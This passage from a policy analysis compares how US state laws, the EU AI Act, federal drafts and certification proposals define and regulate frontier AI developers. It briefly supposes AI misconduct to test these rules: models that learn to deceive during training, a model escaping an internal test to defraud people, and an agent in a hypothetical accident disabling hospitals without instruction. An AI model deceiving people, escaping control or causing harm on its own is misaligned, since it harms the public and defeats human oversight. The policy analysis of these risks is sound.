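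Some foreign victims might be able to sue a solvent defendant in their own region. Under the EU's product liability directive, if the manufacturer of a defective product is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The representative that the AI Act requires might qualify, though such firms would be unlikely to represent a frontier developer without insurance or a promise of repayment. A cloud company that sold the agent in Europe under its own name could be liable as if it were the manufacturer, and it might have billions of euros of property there. The hospital still could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons.

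## The "frontier developer" as a category in statute

An organisation can fall into a regulatory category without applying to anyone or changing its legal form. The US Family and Medical Leave Act, for example, requires private employers with at least 50 employees to offer unpaid leave, and a business becomes covered by hiring enough people. California, New York and Illinois have used the same method for frontier AI developers.

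New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a sufficiently large model. A person can be an individual, a partnership, a company, an association or any other nongovernmental organisation, so OpenAI's public benefit corporation, Google and a nonprofit laboratory could all qualify. The word "nongovernmental" excludes a government agency's laboratory, however powerful its models.

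### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws state it as a power of ten, usually 10^26 in the United States. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips would take about 12 days.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) identifies two main advantages of a compute threshold. Capabilities tend to rise with compute, and a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before it starts training, so it knows early whether a rule will apply. The paper also notes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold starts to miss dangerous models. Computing also gets cheaper, so small companies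 eventually cross a threshold that only very rich ones could once reach.

Legislators tried to correct for both problems in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, but in different versions. The May version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The performance test would have continued to cover capable models as algorithms improved. The final version replaced it with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. This would have spared small companies as compute prices fell, but it would not have covered models that reached the same performance with less compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

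### Regulating models, uses or companies

SB 1047 was model-based, meaning its duties depended on a property of an individual model. A use-based rule depends on what someone does with AI, such as screening job applicants. An entity-based rule depends on what an organisation is or spends. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should mainly be entity-based. They would keep some rules on models and uses, and their proposal excludes narrow systems, such as software that classifies images. Ramakrishnan is the Yale tort scholar, and Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after writing the paper.

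Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use-based rules can deal with the dangers that most concern them. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users cannot detect or fix the problem, and they may be its victims. Use-based rules can also burden far more people than rules for frontier developers. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill also covered AI used for small steps towards such decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that a company advertising a job on social media might therefore have had to assess the platform's algorithm.

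### What compute thresholds miss

Their case against compute thresholds starts with OpenAI's o1, which came out the month SB 1047 was vetoed. OpenAI trained o1 by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning, to reason at length before answering. The model did better on many tasks when it had more time to think, but the computation a model does while answering does not count as training compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the gain from this kind of reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms.

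Developers can also split a task among many small models working in parallel. Together, a hundred of them may be as dangerous as one large model, even though none crosses the threshold.

Lawmakers must decide which operations to count. Developers often train a model on text that another model produced, so lawmakers must decide whether to include the operations used to produce that text. They must also decide how to treat training runs that fail and restart, and models that go on learning after release. A harder case is a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a second model below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer all of these questions. But states might answer them differently, so a model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another, and developers might adjust their methods to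 stay just under the threshold.

A legislature could define the category by a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive, instead of by compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early for that. Experts disagree about how to measure such properties, which may first appear in the middle of training. If discovering a danger brought a company under regulation, the company would also have a reason not to look for one. That would be a serious loss, because the public relies largely on developers' own tests to learn about these dangers.

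### Dangers outside any one model

Some dangers come from how a company behaves and have little to do with any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. Another fails to vet its staff, and an employee sabotages its safety systems. A third quietly abolishes an internal committee meant to catch such failures. A rule about the properties of models would cover none of these acts.

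Companies also use their own models internally, sometimes before anyone outside knows that the models exist. If a developer uses one to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the model, but also on the trading strategy, the other software involved and the people supervising it. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a very capable agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons is combined with a much weaker model that has it.

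Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. The United States requires approval for each drug, because a company's later actions do not usually make a pill it has already sold more dangerous. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole, because a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, since attackers keep finding new ways to trick it and the developer must keep monitoring and repairing it.

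The comparison fits a company that sells access to models on its own computers. It fits less well once a company publishes a model's weights, because the company can no longer watch or repair the copies. The published model is then more like the pill. Size is also an imperfect guide to risk, even in banking. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest automatic supervision of American banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop a wider run.

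### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for an entity-based law. It would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on training advanced models with large and varied data counts, and the work's stated or foreseeable aim must be to match or exceed typical human abilities across many kinds of task. They give the $1 billion figure only as an example, and a legislature could count only spending on computing, or combine several measures.

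The paper argues that a trigger based on a company's spending would probably need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. Generalist legislators can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. Startups would be exempt, and regulators could concentrate on the five to ten American firms that the paper counts at the frontier.

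The wording leaves some problems of definition. Accountants would have to decide whether a new data centre that trains models at night and serves customers by day counts as a research expense. Companies could also dispute the foreseeable aim of a project. But most large companies already keep audited accounts and report research spending, so a regulator would have records to start from. A regulator assessing training compute would depend mostly on what the developer disclosed.

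The trigger does not determine what the covered companies must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, and take no position on most of it. But an entity-based law could make disclosure simpler. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capability it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling, and report major decisions in between. No one would then have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, as they must when companies report on each new model.

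### Two objections

A company might try to escape the law by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic. Under the integrated enterprise test in labour law, firms that are separate on paper can count as one employer if they share management and operations. Banking regulators apply similar tests to companies under common control. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, and other courts can pierce the corporate veil. Any evasion would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

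This answer seems right, because a legislature can write common control into its definition, whereas an accident victim has to persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil. The state laws on frontier AI include common control when they measure a developer's revenue.

The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. As algorithms improve, a model that costs little to train in a few years might help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede this, and write that they have no very good answer to how the law should deal with such models. A different entity-based law might apply if only a manageable number of firms could build them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable. Strict limits on who may possess or use a capable model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries.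 They recommend heavy public investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need separate rules because their models would pose the newest dangers.

In the findings of SB 53, its 2025 law, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed.

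### The three state laws

SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), classifies developers by compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A subsidiary with no sales of its own can therefore qualify as a large frontier developer because of its parent's revenue.

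New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version identified large developers by their computing. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million and each later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call it a significant step beyond the California and New York laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* because it requires independent audits. The definitions in the three laws are nearly identical in wording.

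The EU's AI Act defines a category of model, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and has no category for developers of a certain size. A model belongs to this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users, and can change the threshold. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

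| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing from January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 | Duties August 2025; Commission's powers August 2026 |
| Model test | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed over 10^25; Commission can add others |
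| Company test for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million revenue, with affiliates | Over $500 million revenue, with affiliates | Over $500 million revenue, with affiliates | None |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | Not in the Act itself |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

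The central duty in the American laws is to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it and obey it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company writes these rules itself, and the state can fine it for breaking them, which turns a formerly voluntary policy into a legal duty.

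The laws do not stop a company from writing weak rules or weakening them later, but they do make such changes public. In California, a company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause would have been lawful under such a rule if it published its reasons.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a requirement that large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit mainly establishes whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer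 that faithfully followed a poor framework could still pass.

New York and Illinois also make large developers file a statement of their names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and pay a share of the cost of running the law. Developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This requirement is closer to a register than a licence, because neither law gives officials a ground for refusing a complete statement. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day.

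### Gaps in the definitions

All three laws fine only large frontier developers for breaking the main duties, although smaller ones must also publish a short report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This looks deliberate, since the legislatures wanted to spare smaller companies. It also means that whether a rich laboratory with no sales complies depends mostly on its goodwill.

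California's law may leave a smaller gap for corporate groups. It combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing, and its definition refers to the operations that "the person has used". Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds another 6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total exceeds the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company has used that much. This gap is less likely in New York and Illinois, whose definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert". A Californian court would probably disregard such an arrangement, but the legislature could remove the doubt with a one-line amendment.

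### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 line

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

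Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer. One model above the threshold of 10^26 training operations is enough, the status has no expiry date, and the company's revenue is far above $500 million. But most of the duties concern "frontier models", which excludes models below the threshold. If a large frontier developer's most capable model were below it, the developer could release that model without the risk summaries that SB 53 requires for frontier models, and would not have to report an accident the model caused. Anthropic and its main competitors have generally published safety reports anyway. The laws would matter most for a company that stopped publishing them, but that company could argue that its model was below the threshold.

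The size of this gap depends on how one counts. The state laws count the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If Anthropic calculated its figures differently, some of its models might cross the threshold under the legal method. SB 53 does not mention failed runs or training text generated by other models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expected to cause trouble. Outsiders had overestimated the numbers, so a state official would have little to rely on except the company's own account.

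The chapter of California's SB 53 that protects employees who report dangers covers risks from any broadly trained "foundation model", not only frontier models. It could therefore protect an engineer at a frontier developer who told the state attorney general about a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Illinois limits the equivalent protection to reports about frontier models.

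The EU's threshold is more robust, because the presumption still covers models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and the Commission can designate models below that range. China's proposed export controls can also cover a model that took fewer than 10^26 operations if it places high in performance rankings. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, but only the legislature can adopt them.

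An entity-based trigger would have covered Anthropic however much it spent on any one model, but it would not have closed the gap by itself. The states already decide which developers have the heaviest duties partly by company size, and most of those duties apply only to models trained with more than a fixed number of operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a different combination, in which training one large model brings a company under the law and the duties extend to all its risky activities. California could come close to that by applying its framework and reporting requirements to every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer builds.

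### Four invented companies

The next table applies three triggers to four invented companies. The model-based trigger is 10^26 operations, the mixed trigger combines compute and revenue as the state laws do, and the entity-based trigger is Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion of research spending.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | Model-based | Mixed | Entity-based |
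|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 3 × 10^26 | $30 billion | $15 billion | Covered | Covered, with all duties | Covered |
| Efficient developer | 6 × 10^25 | $4 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Covered | Covered, with few duties and no fines for breaking them | Covered |
| Small biology-focused developer | 5 × 10^24 | $20 million | $80 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

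Kaplan's statement makes it easy to imagine an efficient developer that has some of the world's best models and has never needed a very large training run. It would therefore have no duties under any of the three state laws, but in the EU the presumption would apply to its largest model.

A laboratory may raise money from investors and plan to sell nothing until its system is very powerful. A mixed trigger would require almost nothing of it, because the public reports are due only when a company makes a model available to others. The main danger would come from internal use and theft, the risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law about models handles worst. Research spending is a much better measure of such a company than revenue.

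All three triggers miss the biology-focused developer, even if its model is the most useful of the four to someone making a weapon. Thresholds low enough to include it would also include many harmless companies. The Commission could designate the developer's model only if the model were general-purpose and had capabilities or an impact comparable to the most advanced ones. A rule about particular capabilities or biological data would suit this company better than any definition of a frontier developer.

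### The test accident under the state laws

None of the three laws would have let an official stop the model's release in the test accident, but they could have helped directors learn of the danger earlier. Large frontier developers in California must give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Illinois requires the same. In version B, where the model acts without instruction and employees may see warning signs months ahead, this is probably the most useful provision in California's law.

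The definition of catastrophic risk covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A model that disables hospitals on its own meets the last description. If a customer directed the attack step by step, the developer could argue that the law doesn't cover the incident because a person was supervising. The case would be harder to decide if the customer gave one instruction and walked away.

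The fines would hardly affect the outcome. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came to about $84,000 a minute, so a $1 million fine equals about 12 minutes of revenue. The money goes to the state, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits based on their laws. Victims can still sue for negligence, since all three laws leave other legal duties in place. If a hospital showed that the developer had skipped a test required by its own published framework, the hospital would have strong evidence of carelessness.

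If the agent's training had used fewer than 10^26 operations, these laws would not even have required the developer to file an incident report.

### Federal proposals

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft borrowed most of the states' definitions, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies several differences. A company would need more than $50 million in revenue to be a frontier developer, so a laboratory with no product would have no duties. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. Federally licensed auditors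 would check compliance and also judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, which the Illinois audit does not clearly do.

For three years, the draft would have preempted (overridden) state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would have left in place laws of general application, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the effect to be greatest on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It warns that the line between development and deployment is hard to draw, because a rule about how companies offer a chatbot may in practice require them to train it differently.

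Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had proposed a similar approach, which it calls "reverse federalism." States would try out rules, Congress would adopt what they have in common, and federal law would then override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI would add compulsory federal testing of the most capable models before release. The testers could recommend changes but not block a release, and a company could go ahead without penalty if the testers missed their deadline. This would give the government more information than any state law does, while leaving the release decision to the company. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harm, so the negligence claims in the test accident would presumably survive.

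Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would leave state laws in force if they are more protective than the federal one. The full text had not appeared by the end of November.

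Industry groups want a single national rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that differing state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

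Schruers's argument is persuasive for AI law in general, since states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by his association's count. It is much weaker for the frontier developer category. Three states have near-identical definitions that exempt small businesses from the heaviest duties, and a company could comply with all three states' laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Fiefia's worry about speed seems well founded, because the 10^26 threshold, which the federal bill retains, already failed to cover leading models in 2026.

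The states have partly prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own, and Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its whole law if that rule also requires comparable audits.

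The White House has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some of these laws. Neither step has the force of a statute, and political pressure may have had more effect. Fiefia's own bill, which used the same thresholds as California's, passed a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

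The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take.

If Congress adopts a floor, someone will have to compare state and federal rules one by one. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than the 15 days in the June draft. Audit rules are harder to rank. Illinois requires one audit a year, which looks weaker than the draft, which would have required one every six months from a licensed auditor. But a company might meet the Illinois definition and not the federal one. Courts would probably have to decide such cases.

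## Licences, certificates, charters and utility status

The state laws on frontier AI apply to any company that fits a definition, and they give no official the power to refuse permission to release a model. A government that wants that power can give individual developers a special status. Under a licensing law, an activity is illegal until an official permits it, and the official can attach conditions or withdraw permission later. A certificate usually leaves the activity legal for everyone but gives an advantage to companies that meet a standard. Governments also impose statuses on companies that never applied for one, for example by declaring a railway a common carrier or barring a supplier from defence work.

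No American statute requires developers to get a licence before they train or release a general-purpose AI model. Scholars have proposed several such licensing systems, and California enacted a weak version of one. In June 2026 the federal government began to control some releases without a licensing statute.

### Ball's certification scheme

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, sets out a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A legislature would create a commission of officials with expertise in AI and outside members, such as academics. The commission would license private organisations to write safety and security standards, after checking their technical skill and independence from the industry. A developer could choose one of these organisations to certify it and audit it once a year. Certification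 would give the developer a safe harbour (legal protection for those who meet stated conditions) from all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

A developer would lose the safe harbour by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, which is a much worse failure than ordinary carelessness. The safe harbour would also not cover claims under statutes, such as consumer protection laws, or harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball thinks a developer should be open to a lawsuit if its model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding people.

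Certifiers would compete for clients, so Ball includes safeguards against lax ones. A certifier could withdraw a developer's certificate. The commission would audit certifiers periodically and could revoke the licence of one that had, for example, ignored violations. Revocation would end the protection of every company the certifier had approved. Developers would therefore have a reason to choose a stricter certifier, since they could lose their protection if another client of a lenient one caused a major harm. To keep certifiers independent, a statute could require their staff to sell shares in AI companies, bar people who had recently worked in the industry from their boards, and limit how many of their employees came from it.

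Ball wants several certifiers because nobody yet knows the best way to check a frontier developer. One might specialise in models with published weights, and another might use AI agents to monitor its clients continuously. The commission would judge whether applicants were competent to do what they proposed, but would have no general power to write rules.

### Why developers might deserve protection

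Ball's main argument is that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball thinks the foreseeability test in negligence law would set almost no limit on the liability of a company selling general intelligence, because people can use it for nearly anything.

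Ball also doubts that courts would set good standards. Judges and juries without expertise would write them, in whatever order cases arrived, and claimants would tend to sue the richest company involved instead of the most culpable one. Roughly half the money from American tort cases goes to lawyers' fees and other costs. Ball contrasts this with the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which delivers an estimated 85 percent to victims.

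The vaccine comparison weakens Ball's case as much as it helps it. Congress protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits in 1986, but it also created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people whom vaccines injure. Ball's scheme has no such fund. The telephone comparison is also imperfect, because a developer trains its model to refuse some requests, while a phone company does not decide which requests its network will carry out. The fear of unlimited liability seems overstated, because American courts already decline to hold companies liable for many foreseeable crimes by their customers.

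Ball is more persuasive on prevention. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and most cases settle without a court deciding what the company should have done. An annual audit could find a weakness before anyone exploited it.

### What became of SB 813

A California bill, SB 813, began as a broader version of this scheme. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this as near-total immunity that would also have protected businesses using a certified product. If a company had put certified self-driving software into its vehicles despite noticing serious safety problems, and one of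 the vehicles had killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer.

The committee's staff objected that negligence law gives companies a reason to keep looking for dangers, and that immunity would remove it. A business using a certified model might avoid examining it, since knowledge of a danger could help to prove intent. Certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, and it was unclear whether the attorney general could monitor them. Consumer lawyers argued that the defence was unnecessary because courts could already consider whether a company had met a good private standard, and that victims should not lose their claims because a certifier's standard was inadequate. Industry groups also opposed the bill, partly because they found terms such as "heightened care" too vague.

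The staff also noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his paper. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. These interests are a good reason to examine who would gain from the details, though they do not refute his arguments.

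In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken due care unless the victim produced evidence to the contrary. The bill then stalled in another committee for the rest of the year. The Senate passed a version in January 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a state commission and certifiers in that version but lists no protection from lawsuits. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

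Governor Newsom signed a still weaker version on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that met the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is close to what the consumer lawyers had said courts could already do. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

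California therefore has a system for recognising certifiers but gives developers little reason to use them. Some demand may come from Illinois, which will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors from the same date. An auditor with a Californian designation might be an obvious choice.

### A certified developer in the test accident

Suppose Congress had enacted Ball's main scheme and the developer in the test accident held a certificate. In version A, where a customer misused the model, the developer would owe American victims nothing for the misuse unless they could show recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, for example that staff had seen the attack under way and left the account open. Without such proof, the developer would keep most or all of its $40 billion. The victims could sue the customer, who could pay very little of their $120 billion in losses.

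A German court applying German law would have no reason to follow an American safe harbour. If foreign victims could enforce their $80 billion of claims against the developer's American assets, and Americans could not claim, the foreign victims would share the $42 billion and recover up to 52 cents on the dollar. Congress would probably not accept that. It has already barred American courts from enforcing many foreign libel judgments, and it could do the same for foreign judgments against the developer, which would leave foreign victims with whatever the developer owned abroad.

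Version B, where the model acted without instruction, would probably fall outside the safe harbour, which covers misuse by others. A customer who gave the agent an ordinary task has not misused it. The victims would then have the same claims as they would against any other developer. But the developer would have a strong incentive to call the accident misuse, and might argue that the customer had given the agent more access than the manual recommended or had switched off a confirmation step. Because $42 billion would depend on the word "misuse", the statute would have to define it carefully.

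Ball considers a version that would suit the test accident better, in which the full safe harbour would apply only below a fixed amount of damage, such as $500 million, or a fixed number of deaths. Above that threshold, the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection at all. His arguments are stronger for everyday misuse of a useful product than for a disaster in which the public would want the developer to have everything it owns at stake. But someone would have to estimate the damage before any trial.

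| Rule in force | Version A: a customer misuses the model | Version B: the model acts without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Liable if careless | Liable if careless |
| Ball's main scheme | Liable only if reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | Probably liable if careless |
| Ball's version with a damage limit | Liable if careless, perhaps with a presumption in the developer's favour | Probably liable if careless |
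| SB 813 as of March 2025 | For injury and property damage, liable only for intentional misconduct | The same |
| SB 813 as signed | Liable if careless; an audit counts as evidence | The same |

The certificate might have prevented version A. Ball says a governance system should encourage protection against jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit use, among other things, and a strict certifier would presumably have tested both.

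### Registration and regulatory markets

The law professor Gillian Hadfield would make oversight compulsory. She argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that governments cannot write sensible rules for frontier models because private companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. A regulator can buy a car, crash it and take it apart, but cannot do the equivalent with a proprietary model that runs on its developer's computers.

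Hadfield wants a national register of the most advanced models. A developer would have to tell the government how much computing and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The information would be confidential, and the developer would not have to meet any safety standard to register. New York and Illinois already make large developers file statements, but these mainly identify the company and its owners.

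Unusually, business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do if they fail to check that a worker may legally work in the country. Foreign developers would have to register to sell to law-abiding businesses. Officials could also suspend a registration, and customers would then have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". Customers' software might have to check the register each time it sent the model a request.

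In the test accident, an off-switch would work better for version B than for version A. Once officials traced the first failures to the agent, they could suspend it, and hospitals and businesses running it in good faith would shut it down. The criminal in version A would ignore the register, so the developer would still have to cut off the account.

Registration would only give the government information and a way to stop a model. To set safety requirements, Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would specify outcomes, for example that a model must not raise the risk of a terrorist group making a biological weapon above the risk from existing tools. Licensed private regulators would turn each outcome into tests and procedures, and every developer covered by the law would have to hire one and stay in good standing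 with it. A regulator whose methods failed to deliver the outcome would lose its licence.

Ball cites this work as one of his main sources, but his certificate is voluntary, and developers who refuse it would remain exposed to lawsuits. Hadfield's system would be mandatory and give developers no immunity. It looks better for victims and for safety, since the most reckless developer is probably the least likely to volunteer, but it is harder to enact because it would impose a duty on companies without giving them anything they want.

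### Whether private regulators would be strict

Both schemes risk capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Hadfield replies that public regulators are also vulnerable, through campaign donations, officials who hope for industry jobs, and budgets that politicians control. A private regulator wants clients, but it loses all its market share if the government finds that it has failed. She argues that capture of a private regulator is probably no more likely than capture of a public agency, and may be less likely.

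American finance has a similar arrangement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, writes rules for securities dealers and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. But the Authority has no competitors, so it is weak evidence about what happens when firms can choose their regulator. Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

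The threat of losing its licence would worry a private regulator only if the government were willing to revoke it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a criminal conviction connected with its client Enron, leaving four large firms. When one of them, KPMG, admitted fraud over tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors agreed not to pursue a conviction that might have destroyed it too. With perhaps five frontier developers and two or three certifiers, a commission would face the same problem. Under Ball's scheme, revoking one licence could strip half the industry of its protection at once, so officials might hesitate to do it.

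Hadfield's system also depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. This is realistic for self-driving cars, which have accidents often enough to measure. For catastrophes that have never happened, officials would have to judge whether a regulator's tests would have prevented one, which requires much of the expertise that the system is supposed to make unnecessary. The system might work well for everyday harms but need direct government testing for the worst ones.

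### What a special charter can add

Founders can now create an ordinary corporation by filing a form, but for most of history they needed a charter, which a ruler or legislature granted to one particular company. Hadfield notes that the charters of guilds and early trading companies controlled who could enter a trade and divided the gains between members and rulers. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the English East India Company a 15-year monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope.

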